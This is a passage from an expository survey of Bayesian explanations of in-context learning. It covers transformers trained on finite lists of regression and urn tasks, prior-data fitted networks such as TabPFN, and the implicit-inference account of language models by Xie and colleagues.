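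The direction encodes which causes the evidence favors but not how much evidence there is, so two effects that agree leave the activations at about the same point along it as one does. The second effect strengthens the belief mostly through the final normalization, which rescales the activations to a fixed size. The activations are smaller after two symbols than after one, so rescaling enlarges the belief. For symbols for which training omitted the two-effect case, the activations shrank only about two thirds as much, and the networks favored the right cause with too little confidence.

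## Linear regression with a limited set of training tasks

In most of the experiments so far, every training sequence came from a newly drawn coin, table or bandit, so new tasks followed the same distribution as the training tasks, and one Bayes predictor was best for both. If the trainer reuses a fixed list of tasks, the memorizing predictor, whose prior is the list, has the lowest possible training loss, but the generalizing predictor, whose prior is the distribution the list was drawn from, is best on new tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on lists of different lengths to see which predictor they would learn.

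### Two predictors for the same points

A task in this study is a linear rule with eight inputs. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its own slope, plus random noise with variance 0.25. Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew M tasks, taking each slope from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For every training sequence, they picked one of the M tasks at random and generated 16 points from it with fresh inputs and noise, so they could produce unlimited sequences from a limited set of tasks. The transformer learned to predict each output from its inputs and the points before it by minimizing squared loss.

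Both predictors estimate the slopes by their posterior mean, given the earlier points, and apply the estimate to the new input. Write w_i for the slopes of task i, x_j and y_j for the inputs and output of an earlier point, and σ² for the noise variance. The memorizing predictor's estimate is a weighted average of the M tasks on the list:

`w_mem = Σ_i p_i · w_i,   with p_i proportional to exp( −Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / (2σ²) )`

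The weight p_i is the posterior probability of task i, which falls exponentially as the task's squared errors on the earlier points add up. The generalizing predictor's formula contains no list:

`w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy`

Here X is the table of earlier inputs, with one row per point, y is the column of outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with an added term, σ²I, that pulls the weights toward zero, the center of the bell-curve prior.

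A case with one input shows how much the memorizing predictor and ridge regression can differ. Suppose the list contains only the slopes +1 and −1, and the single observation so far is x = 1, y = 0.5. The slope +1 misses this point by 0.5 and the slope −1 misses it by 1.5. Dividing the squared errors, 0.25 and 2.25, by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 0.5 and 4.5, so the odds in favor of +1 are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The memorizing predictor therefore estimates a slope of 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.96, while ridge regression estimates 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

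Each estimate is correct under its own prior. The table also shows the average squared error of the estimated slope after one observation at x = 1, for slopes from the list and for new slopes drawn from the bell curve.

| Predictor | Estimate for y = 0.5 | Error on listed slopes | Error on new slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Generalizing (ridge) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

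On a new task, the two predictors' estimates differ more as the amount of data grows. After 16 observations at x = 1 with an average output of 0.5, ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.49, while the memorizing predictor estimates 1.00. Like the two-coin predictor on a fair coin, it puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

### From memorizing to generalizing

The main transformer had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks on the list, its loss on listed tasks closely tracked the memorizing predictor's, and it did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. With longer lists, it moved closer to ridge regression on both listed and new tasks. At 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two listed ones, which the memorizing predictor could not solve.

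More training on the same list of tasks should bring a network closer to the lowest training loss, and so to the memorizing predictor. Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and then quadrupling the number of sequences per training step. The extra data moved the network's forecasts closer to the memorizing predictor's for lists of up to 2¹⁴ tasks, but closer to ridge regression for lists of 2¹⁵ or more, even though each task now supplied thousands of sequences. The threshold stayed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks when they doubled the number of training steps instead. They interpret the switch between the two behaviors as a phase transition that would become perfectly sharp with unlimited sequences per task.

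A smaller transformer, with four layers, had its threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training on eight times as much data did not shift it. With up to 2¹⁰ tasks, its predictions first approached ridge regression and later turned toward the memorizing predictor. The turn came later in training when there were more tasks, at a time that grew roughly as M^0.47 for M tasks. With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the network kept approaching ridge regression until training ended. Raventós and colleagues take this break in the pattern as evidence that the networks trained on many tasks were not simply undertrained.

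Adding layers to the small transformer or widening its embeddings (the vectors that represent each input) raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network can store more tasks. Widening the eight-layer transformer made no visible difference. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, lowered the threshold but left the forecasts further from ridge regression. With 8, 16 and 32 inputs the thresholds were roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, a slow increase given that the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

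From 2¹³ training tasks on, the transformer beat a blurred version of the task list on new tasks. The researchers built this blurred predictor to test whether the network had stored something similar, replacing each listed task with a small bell curve around it and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The network also does not simply default to ridge regression. When the slopes came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, ridge regression was no longer optimal. The threshold stayed in the same range, and above it the transformer approached the performance of one trained on unlimited new Laplace tasks.

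### Missing the minimum in a useful direction

The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, and any other predictor's loss exceeds that minimum by the average squared difference between its predictions and the memorizing predictor's. A network that reached the minimum would therefore do as poorly on new tasks as the memorizing predictor does. The transformers trained on long lists of tasks could solve new ones only because training had not minimized their loss. Raventós and colleagues therefore call this behavior non-Bayesian, meaning non-Bayesian relative to the training distribution.

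With more than 64 tasks, the transformers moved toward ridge regression even on the listed tasks, and their training loss was measurably above the minimum. They could have done well on new tasks with a lower training loss by following the memorizing predictor whenever a listed task fits the points and switching to ridge regression when none does. The switch would have added almost nothing to the training loss, because points that fit no listed task hardly ever occur in training.

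Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain why training misses its target in the direction of ridge regression. For example, suppose the list contains the slopes +1 and −1, and a predictor can only make estimates proportional to the observed output y. At x = 1, the best such estimate depends only on the mean and variance of the slopes, and the list has the same mean (0) and variance (1) as the bell curve. The best estimate is therefore 0.8y, which is exactly ridge regression, even though it comes from the list alone. The memorizing estimate, tanh(4y), bends toward +1 or −1 because it also uses statistics of the list beyond the mean and variance. A predictor that learns the proportional estimate before the bend will generalize first and memorize later.

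Turnbull and Simon derive this order, with some approximations, for kernel regression, a simpler method that combines fixed features instead of learning its own. As the amount of data grows, kernel regression first learns the average of the listed tasks, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the finer statistics that identify individual tasks. They conclude that the generalizing predictor is approximately an underfitted version of the memorizing one.

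Turnbull and Simon then tested transformers on lists of 256 tasks, all adjusted to have the same mean and the same variance in all directions. The lists differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, which describe how heavy the tails are. On an ordinary random list, the transformer generalized and then began to memorize. When they reduced the list's fourth-order deviation from a bell curve to 30 percent of its original size, the transformer generalized for longer, and when they removed the deviation, it generalized throughout training. In a simpler network with fixed random features, four well-chosen tasks in three dimensions were enough for near-perfect generalization over a billion training samples.

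Because the transformer experiment held the number of tasks fixed, it is good evidence that the number matters mainly because it changes the statistics of the task list. A long random list resembles a bell curve more closely than a short one, so it leaves less for the network to memorize. This argument assumes that new tasks follow a bell curve. If they follow a Laplace distribution instead, the best predictor on new tasks also has to use some of the finer statistics.

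### Weighing loss against complexity

Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues set out to predict which predictor a transformer will resemble after a given amount of training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* covers three settings, each with lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks. The first is linear regression. In the second, balls and urns, the network predicts the color of the next ball drawn from one of the listed urns, given the earlier draws. The generalizing predictor adds one to each color's count, as Laplace's formula does for coins. In the third, the network receives noisy items with binary labels and must label another noisy copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor uses the listed items and their labels and ignores the rest of the sequence, while the generalizing predictor copies the labels of similar items in the sequence.

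In all three settings, short lists led to memorization and long lists to generalization. At intermediate lengths the transformers generalized first and memorized later. To account for this, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. A trained network's forecast is a weighted average

`forecast = p · (memorizing forecast) + (1 − p) · (generalizing forecast)`

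where p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, and the log odds η are

`η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)`

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training data minus the memorizing predictor's. K is a predictor's complexity, estimated by compressing its program together with any table it needs. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity, K_mem, grows with the number of tasks, while the generalizing predictor's complexity, K_gen, stays the same. Early in training the complexity term is larger, which favors the generalizing predictor, but the loss term grows with N and eventually favors the memorizing one.

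The formula has three fitted parameters. A larger α makes additional training steps count for less, β controls how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the overall strength of the evidence from training. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them on 80 percent of the combinations of list length and training time, tested them on the other 20 percent, and report a nearly perfect match on both. Over 72 such grids, each from 11 training runs, the formula explained on average 97 percent of the variance in the transformers' regression forecasts. The average rank correlation for balls and urns was 0.97, and the average agreement in classification was 0.92. Removing any of the three parameters worsened the fit.

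This accuracy is impressive for so few parameters, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out combinations came from the same grids as the fitted ones, and each grid had its own parameter values. All the test sequences came from listed tasks, so the figures don't measure how well the formula predicts behavior on new tasks, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to later work. The complexity estimate failed in three of the classification grids, and they corrected it by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's program by five. They disclose this, but such adjustments can make almost any theory fit.

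A prediction they had not fitted is more informative. The network should switch from generalizing to memorizing when the log odds are zero, which happens after

`N* = [ ln 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ · ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))`

training steps. A longer list increases the numerator, because there is more to store, and decreases ΔL, because a dense list gives nearly the same forecasts as the full distribution. The exponent is greater than 1, which amplifies both effects. If α were 0.5, for instance, the exponent would be 2, and doubling the numerator while halving ΔL would delay memorization by a factor of 16. The formula therefore predicts that the duration of generalization grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks.

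Wurgaft and colleagues checked this with balls and urns. They trained networks for 100,000 steps on up to 128 urns, 2 million steps on 256, and 10 million on 512. The switching time did grow faster than the number of urns. With 256 and 512 urns, the switch came even later than predicted, which they attribute to how they lowered the learning rate during training. With a constant learning rate, some networks leveled off well before full memorization, which the theory does not predict. Lowering the rate over time sometimes fixed this, but in one regression experiment it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

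### Whether generalization can last

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that every network eventually memorizes, so the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found only reflects how long they trained. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, transformers kept getting closer to ridge regression but approached the memorizing predictor even faster. Raventós and colleagues had based their threshold mainly on the distance to ridge regression, and a network that is getting closer could still move away from ridge regression later. However, the newer experiments used different networks and far fewer than 2¹⁵ tasks, so they don't show that a transformer above the original threshold would eventually memorize.

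A theory with no fitted parameters also predicts memorization. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives how much data each predictor requires in the balls-and-urns task. Fully describing the urns takes about as many numbers as the number of urns times the number of colors. A learner that uses its data optimally starts to distinguish individual urns once the total number of draws in training exceeds that product. With 512 urns, 32 colors and 128 draws per sequence, the product is 16,384 draws, or only 128 sequences. The data needed for the add-one rule depends on the number of colors and the sequence length but not on the number of urns. If there are enough urns, a network will therefore learn the add-one rule first, and doubling the number of urns doubles the amount of data needed for memorization to begin.

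Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers with different numbers of urns and colors. When they plotted the losses against the number of draws divided by the product of urns and colors, the memorization curves coincided, as predicted. They conclude that generalization is inevitably lost as data accumulate, unless limits on the network's size or training prevent this. In their account, the duration of generalization is proportional to the number of urns, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found that it grows faster. However, Cagnetta and Christensen count the data available to a carefully tuned network, while Wurgaft and colleagues count the steps of one particular training procedure.

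A network's size can set such a limit. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on lists of Markov chains. They estimate by extrapolation that with about 5,000 chains the model will not memorize any of them. Whether the network memorizes depends on both the number of chains and the space it has to represent them. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) contains a related result for a simplified model of training with an explicit solution. The training loss falls with either 10 or 100 tasks, but the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 and falls steadily with 100. A network that cannot store its list of tasks therefore seems able to generalize permanently. If the network can store the list, the evidence favors eventual memorization, although this may take longer than any practical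 training run.

### A second prior after the fact

A skeptic could object that these studies rescue the Bayesian account by adding a prior. The derivation gives only the memorizing predictor. When the transformers departed from it, researchers described them as Bayesian under a wider prior, and when neither prior fit, the researchers mixed the two. One can always find some prior that fits a forecaster's behavior after the fact, as the discussion of empty Bayesian claims showed.

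This objection does not rule out the wider prior itself. The experimenters drew the list from that prior, and its predictions follow from a formula with no adjustable parameters, so they could have failed, as those of the blurred list did. The objection is stronger against the choice between the two priors. The derivation implies that a network at the minimum of the loss memorizes the list, whatever its length, and it does not predict when a real network will do otherwise. For networks trained on long lists, the claim that training yields approximately the Bayes predictor for the training distribution did not predict behavior on new tasks well.

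A mixture whose weight the analyst picks separately for each condition would not fix this. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, an earlier method of this kind would need more than 900 fitted weights for many of their grids. Their formula needs three and makes a new prediction that turned out roughly right, so it is more than a redescription. They argue that one should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, and they add two, a preference for simple predictors and diminishing returns from training. Cagnetta and Christensen call that framework "phenomenological" because it assumes these tendencies and fits their strength. Their own theory derives the amounts of data from the properties of the urns, which answers the objection much better, though so far only for this one setting.

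The mixture formula also departs from Bayesian inference, because the weight p depends on training but not on the current sequence. In the example with slopes +1 and −1, suppose training has given the memorizing predictor a weight of 0.9. After 16 observations at x = 1 that average 0.5, the data are about 650 times as probable under the bell curve as under the list. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior applied would reduce the memorizing predictor's weight to about 1 percent and estimate a slope of 0.50. The formula keeps the weight at 0.9 and estimates 0.95. Tests on new tasks could distinguish the two methods, but Wurgaft and colleagues did not run them.

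Turnbull and Simon's account does not need a second prior. They argue that the network is always learning the memorizing predictor, and that generalization is an intermediate stage. They used this account to predict the effect of altering the list's fourth-order statistics, and the transformers behaved as predicted. The Bayesian derivation then describes the predictor reached at the end of training, and a separate theory of what networks learn first explains the behavior before that point.

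### Reading out a transformer's prior

All these comparisons use forecasts, which do not always reveal the beliefs behind them. In July 2026, Aswadi and colleagues therefore used a method they call predictive Monte Carlo, which had recovered a transformer's prior over coin biases, to study regression. They give the transformer random inputs and sample the outputs from its forecasts, so the network must forecast a full probability distribution and not just a mean. An ordinary least-squares fit to the completed sequence then gives one sample of the slopes.

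For a transformer trained on a list of eight regression tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated near the slopes on the list and did not resemble the bell curve. After a prompt of eight points from a listed task, the recovered posterior closely matched the memorizing predictor's. With longer lists, the recovered posterior moved away from the memorizing predictor's and toward the generalizing predictor's. With 32 tasks, the recovered posterior first approached the generalizing predictor's during training and later turned toward the memorizing predictor's. The threshold and the temporary generalization therefore appear in the transformer's recovered posterior as well as in its forecasts.

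Aswadi and colleagues found the same two patterns for balls and urns and for Markov chains, although the recovered beliefs matched less clearly for the chains. For balls and urns with prompts of 16 draws, the recovered posteriors showed a transition between the predictors as the list grew, but a comparison of forecasts did not. The method is less useful for identifying the prior when the list is long, because a long list resembles the distribution it was drawn from.

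The result for new regression tasks is harder to interpret. When a prompt came from a task outside the list of eight, the recovered posterior matched neither reference predictor. The transformer may have a different implicit posterior on such tasks, or the method may not be valid there, because it assumes that the order of the points eventually stops mattering in the transformer's own continuations. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify this assumption and know of no practical way to do so. When the recovered posterior matches a known one, the match supports interpreting it as the transformer's own, but no such check is available for new tasks.

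## Networks trained on synthetic datasets to do statistics

In the experiments so far, researchers chose a prior to test the theory, but they can also use the theory to design predictors. Someone who wants predictions under a particular prior can generate artificial datasets from it, train a network on them, and give the network real data. The choice of what to simulate determines which Bayes predictor training pushes the network toward. Researchers call such a network a prior-data fitted network.

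### From a prior to a prediction

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, each with ten measurements and a diagnosis, and wants a probability for the next patient's diagnosis. Here a task is a relationship between measurements and diagnosis, and realistic priors over such relationships rarely give a closed-form Bayes predictor. The usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many samples from the posterior. MCMC is slow and must be rerun for every dataset.

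The designer of a prior-data fitted network does most of the computation once, in advance. They write a program that picks a relationship at random and generates a table of cases from it. This program is the prior. The designer hides the labels of some rows in the table and trains a transformer to predict them from the other rows. The loss is −log q(y | x, D), where D stands for the labeled rows, x for the measurements in a hidden row and y for its label. The designer repeats this with new relationships, often millions of times, adjusting the weights each time, and then freezes the network. The hospital gives it the 200 records and the new patient's measurements as input, and receives probabilities in one pass. (If the outcome is a number, the network divides the possible range into bins and gives each bin a probability.) The designer only has to sample from the prior and never has to calculate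 a posterior, so almost any simulation can be used.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) divides a prior-data fitted network's error on real data into three parts. Prior error arises because real tasks do not follow the prior. Context error remains even with exact Bayesian inference, because a finite dataset does not fully identify the task. Amortization error is the gap between the network's predictions and exact Bayesian predictions under the same prior, and is the only part that training can reduce.

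To measure the gap, they generated tables with realistic columns, took the labels from small neural networks with random weights, and used a large MCMC run as a near-exact reference. The trained network came very close to this reference. The small remaining gap appeared mainly at dataset sizes that were improbable in training, which were small sizes when the training sizes were spread evenly and large sizes when training favored small ones.

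No reference exists for more elaborate priors, so Hülskamp and colleagues compared independently trained networks with each other. More training data reduced the networks' average loss at about the expected rate, but on real datasets two networks of the same design still chose different classes in 4 to 8 percent of cases, depending on the design. In those cases, the two networks cannot both match the Bayes predictor. Averaging eight networks removed some of the error, but averaging cannot remove error that all eight share.

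### TabPFN

The best-known example is TabPFN, a series of networks for tables of data, now developed by the company Prior Labs. The first version handled 1,000 rows of clean numbers, and the current one handles a million. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the prior in most detail. TabPFN-3 trained only on artificial datasets. For each one, a program draws the number of rows and columns and then a random graph whose arrows represent causal influences. It assigns random values to the variables that have no causes, calculates every other variable from its causes using randomly chosen functions, and picks some variables as columns and one as the target. Some of these functions imitate spatial patterns, and other parts of the prior generate data that change over time or test rows that differ systematically from the training rows.

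The current version is from September 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that it leads AutoGluon 1.6, a system that tunes and combines many models, by 130 Elo points on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, while taking a fifth of the time. On the usual Elo scale, this lead means winning about 68 percent of comparisons. A slower variant that does extra computation for each prediction won 96 percent of comparisons with the best method that is not pretrained on other tables. On TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets, the standard version won 91 percent of comparisons with CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, which were the default choice for tabular data for decades.

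Conventional methods still do better on some kinds of dataset. BeyondArena, another benchmark, includes tasks such as making predictions for a hospital that is absent from the labeled data, or for a later period. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned neural networks did better on these grouped and time-ordered datasets and on very large ones. On grouped and time-ordered datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods.

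These results show that the method is useful, but they are little evidence of how close TabPFN comes to its Bayes predictor. Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* that TabPFN's training code is not public, so outsiders cannot sample from its exact prior. They also cite Klötergens and colleagues, who found that the table models they tested give probabilities that cannot all come from one joint distribution. Such inconsistencies are departures from exact Bayesian prediction. They are possible because these models predict a single hidden label from whichever rows they receive, unlike networks that predict a sequence symbol by symbol.

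### Generalizations that follow from averaging

In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained small prior-data fitted networks on finite lists of functions, priors simple enough for them to compute the exact posterior. They then gave the networks points from functions unlike any on the list.

One network was trained only on step functions, which jump once and are otherwise constant, yet it predicted smooth curves. The exact posterior prediction is also smooth, because it averages over all the places where the jump might be. If the data are low up to 0.4 and high from 0.6 onward, with no points between, then a quarter of the plausible steps have jumped by 0.45, so the average there is a quarter of the way from the low value to the high one.

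Another network was trained on waves that complete one and a half cycles between 0 and 1 and differ only in phase. Given points from a wave with a single cycle, it predicted a nearly flat line, although no training wave was flat. None of the training waves fits such data well, so the posterior spreads over many phases, and in their average the peaks of some waves cancel the troughs of others.

In the third result, a network trained on level waves and on sloped straight lines, but never on a sloped wave, correctly continued a slightly sloped wave. Yadlowsky and colleagues had argued in 2023 that transformers do not combine families of functions like this. But the Bayesian account predicts the combination, because a posterior that gives some weight to lines and some to waves has an average with both a slope and a wave. A network that only looked up the most similar training function would produce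 none of the three results.

The match is good evidence that the networks are approximately Bayes-optimal, because Müller and colleagues fixed the priors in advance and the exact posterior has no adjustable parameters. However, the comparisons are mostly plots of average predictions, so they do not test whether the networks also matched the spread of the posterior.

### Failures of the posterior and failures of the network

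Sometimes the Bayes predictor generalizes badly, and a network that imitates it perfectly will do so too. Müller and colleagues trained a network on functions with a single step, up or down, then tested it on data that rise and later fall again. An average of two steps could fit such data exactly. For example, suppose the true function is 0, then 0.4, then 0 again, with equally many points in each part. Averaging a step from −0.4 up to 0.4 with a step from 0.4 down to −0.4 gives this function. But Bayes' rule weights each step by how well it fits alone, and each of these steps misses two thirds of the points by 0.4. A step from 0 to 0.2 misses as many points by only 0.2, and so does a step from 0.2 to 0. The posterior therefore favors this second pair, whose average is 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, which is much too flat. More data make the problem worse by further reducing the first pair's weight relative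 to the second's. In the experiment, both the exact posterior and the network gave predictions that were too flat.

A wrong prior can also make a predictor increasingly confident in a wrong answer, as happened when the two-coin predictor was tested on a fair coin. Müller and colleagues calculated a variant with biases of 0.3 and 0.6, in which the forecast for a fair coin first improves and then gets worse. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.6 coin by 8/7. If heads and tails come up equally often, the forecast starts at 0.45, passes the correct value of 0.5 after about ten tosses, and then approaches 0.6.

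Other failures come from the network itself. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small networks to label the input 0 as class 0 and the input 1 as class 1. All of them learned the task, but their predictions differed for inputs in between, which lie outside the support of the training distribution. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs brought the region between 0 and 1 into the support, and the networks then behaved much more predictably there. Predictions can also fail inside the support. When the researchers made the rise-and-fall data less and less probable under the prior, the network's predictions stopped matching the posterior and roughly matched the nearest data point instead.

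A third failure came from the architecture. The networks receive the rows of a dataset without order, and attention takes weighted averages. An average of identical items is the same whether there are two or a hundred, so a network that received only heads made the same forecast however many there were. The exact forecast under that experiment's prior rises from 0.66 after one head to 0.91 after ten. Training cannot fix this because the network cannot represent the Bayes predictor.

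The network's prediction can depart from the exact Bayesian posterior and still be closer to the truth. With more points from a sloped wave, the exact posterior moved to a wrong answer, while the network kept predicting a sloped wave.

### Datasets larger than those in training

Users often give these networks more rows than any training dataset had. The second version of TabPFN was trained on datasets of at most 2,048 rows but remained competitive on datasets of up to 10,000. The derivation does not explain this, since larger datasets lie outside the support of the training distribution. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) looked for the explanation in the architecture in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*. They studied Gaussian process regression, where the prior favors functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs and the exact posterior has a formula.

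They prove that a transformer can compute the posterior mean by successive correction, with one round per attention layer. If u(x) is the current estimate at input x, a layer changes it to

`u(x) + η · [ Σ_i κ(x_i, x) · (y_i − u(x_i)) − σ² · u(x) ]`

where κ measures the similarity of two inputs, σ² is the noise variance, and η is a step size stored in the weights. The sum moves the estimate toward the observed outputs, and the last term pulls it back toward zero, the prior mean. The same procedure yields the posterior variance, and a final part of the network turns both into probabilities for the bins.

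The difficulty is that the sum grows with the number of rows. In the simplest case, with n noisy observations at a single input, κ is 1 and each layer multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η(n + σ²). With σ² = 0.25 and η = 0.01, one layer removes almost all the error for 100 rows. For 300 rows the factor is about −2, so the error doubles in size at every layer. For 10 rows the factor is about 0.90, so 42 percent of the error remains after eight layers.

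Normalization solves this by dividing the correction by the total similarity, which is n in this example. The factor becomes 1 − η(1 + σ²/n), and a single step size works for any number of rows. Averaging also prevented the other networks from counting heads, but Kang and colleagues' design avoids that problem because it divides the σ² term by the total similarity too, so the pull toward the prior weakens as rows accumulate.

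When the inputs differ, depth matters because some features of the function take many more rounds of correction than others as the number of rows grows. For a common choice of κ, the number of layers that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows. This guarantee applies to a deliberately restricted network, and trained networks may need fewer layers.

Kang and colleagues then trained networks on datasets of 64 to 128 rows and tested them on datasets of 40 to 200 rows. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply without normalization but stayed stable with it. In further tests on up to 1,024 rows, more layers and a wider range of training sizes both reduced the error, but each network's error still grew with dataset size. The proofs cover only Gaussian processes, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The experiments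 support the predicted roles of normalization and depth but do not establish that a trained TabPFN works by successive correction.

### Choosing the prior

If a network generalizes according to its prior, its designers should be able to correct a weakness by changing the data they simulate. Prior Labs did this repeatedly. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with rapid oscillations, so the company improved the wave functions in the prior, and TabPFN-3 predicted them well. For TabPFN-3.5, it added more realistic datasets whose test rows come from a new group, and results on such data improved. The network also changed in both cases, so the changes to the prior may not account for all of the improvement. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) offers a somewhat cleaner comparison, because the developers kept the small architecture of their previous model and greatly expanded the synthetic data. The new model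 surpassed TabPFN-3 and matched Google's TabFM, which is about 21 times as large.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on four models. They described each dataset with 21 statistics and checked how many real benchmark datasets resembled each model's synthetic ones. TabICLv2, the model with the broadest prior, performed best, and 58 percent of TabArena's classification datasets resembled its synthetic datasets. But the link between resemblance and performance mostly disappeared once they controlled for each model's average resemblance, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the prior from that of the architecture and training.

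Networks trained on deliberately wrong priors give more direct evidence. In *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to estimate how a treatment affects different individuals. Under one prior, the data record every common cause of treatment and outcome. On data with hidden common causes, networks trained on this prior did consistently worse than networks whose prior matched how the data were generated.

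A wrong prior can also mislead a network through the features alone. In a random causal graph, the same mechanism generates the features and the label, so the features are evidence about the task. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that this lets a network learn from unlabeled rows, but that under a wrong prior the network can favor tasks that fit the features over tasks that fit the labels. If the features in each row favor task A by 3 to 1 and the label favors task B by 2 to 1, each row multiplies the odds for A by 1.5. After 20 rows the odds for A exceed 3,000 to 1, although the labels alone favor B by about a million to 1.

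Networks that do well on tasks far outside their prior are the most serious challenge to this account. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained each network on a single real table, using different columns as the target. A network trained only on the pixel values of handwritten digits predicted Californian house prices well. One trained on a table about colleges performed almost as well as a random forest, a standard tree-based method, across 107 unrelated datasets. Performance depended most on the number of different prediction tasks drawn from the table. Networks trained on five tasks were barely better than chance, while those trained on tens of thousands were good.

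Shaheen and colleagues, who include Frank Hutter, a co-author of the 2024 study, find the Bayesian interpretation unsatisfying because it requires the prior to cover the new task. They propose that the networks learn to find relevant rows in the input and combine their labels. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the exact posterior mean in Gaussian process regression is also a weighted sum of the observed outputs. But nobody could have derived the success on house prices from a prior over relationships between pixels. A designer can therefore use the prior to predict how a network will behave on tasks the prior covers, and many of its errors on tasks just outside it. Success on tasks far from the prior depends on which general procedure the network happened to learn.

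## Language models tested for Bayesian consistency

The designer of a prior-data fitted network chooses its training distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a language model's training text, so the model cannot be compared exactly with the Bayes predictor. Researchers have instead tested whether language models' forecasts have properties that a Bayesian's forecasts must have under any prior. Most of these properties follow from Bayes' rule only with an added assumption about the data, and much of the disagreement over the results is about that assumption.

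### A hidden concept behind each document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed the account that these tests examine. They wanted to explain how GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could learn a task from a few examples. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish", although such sequences are rare in ordinary text.

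Xie and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a network can predict the next word better if it infers the kind of document. They call this hidden kind the document's concept, which plays the role of the coin's bias. The examples in a prompt are evidence about the concept, and the ideal forecast is the usual average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by the concept's posterior probability.

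Prompts are improbable under the training distribution. In a biography, an occupation such as "physicist" tends to follow "German", but in the prompt the next example starts there, with "Mahatma Gandhi". Each transition between examples is unlikely even under the right concept, and could lead Bayesian inference toward a wrong one.

Xie and colleagues prove that the examples prevail under certain conditions. The network must match the training distribution exactly, and each concept must be a hidden Markov model. The prompt's concept must be among the training concepts. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples, comes only from special hidden states, and must not be much more typical of one concept than another. Under the right concept, the way examples begin must resemble the way text continues after a delimiter, and no transition between hidden states may have probability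 zero. Finally, the right concept θ* must be distinguishable from every wrong concept θ:

`Σ_j KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim`

The left side is the average evidence against θ from all the symbols in one example. The right side bounds the error from an example's unnatural start and its delimiter. If all these conditions hold, the most probable answer under the training distribution converges to the correct one as examples accumulate.

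Suppose each example is typically 10 times as probable under the right concept as under a rival, and each join can favor the rival by at most a factor of 4. Each example multiplies the odds in favor of the right concept by at least 2.5, and ten examples multiply them by about 9,500. If a join could favor the rival by a factor of 12, the theorem would guarantee nothing. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins. The theorem concerns only which answer is most probable, so the probabilities could still be wrong.

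To test the account, Xie and colleagues generated about ten million symbols of artificial text from five concepts and trained transformers and LSTMs on it. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept or had random transitions, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. The failure on new concepts is good evidence for the account, because a concept with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability.

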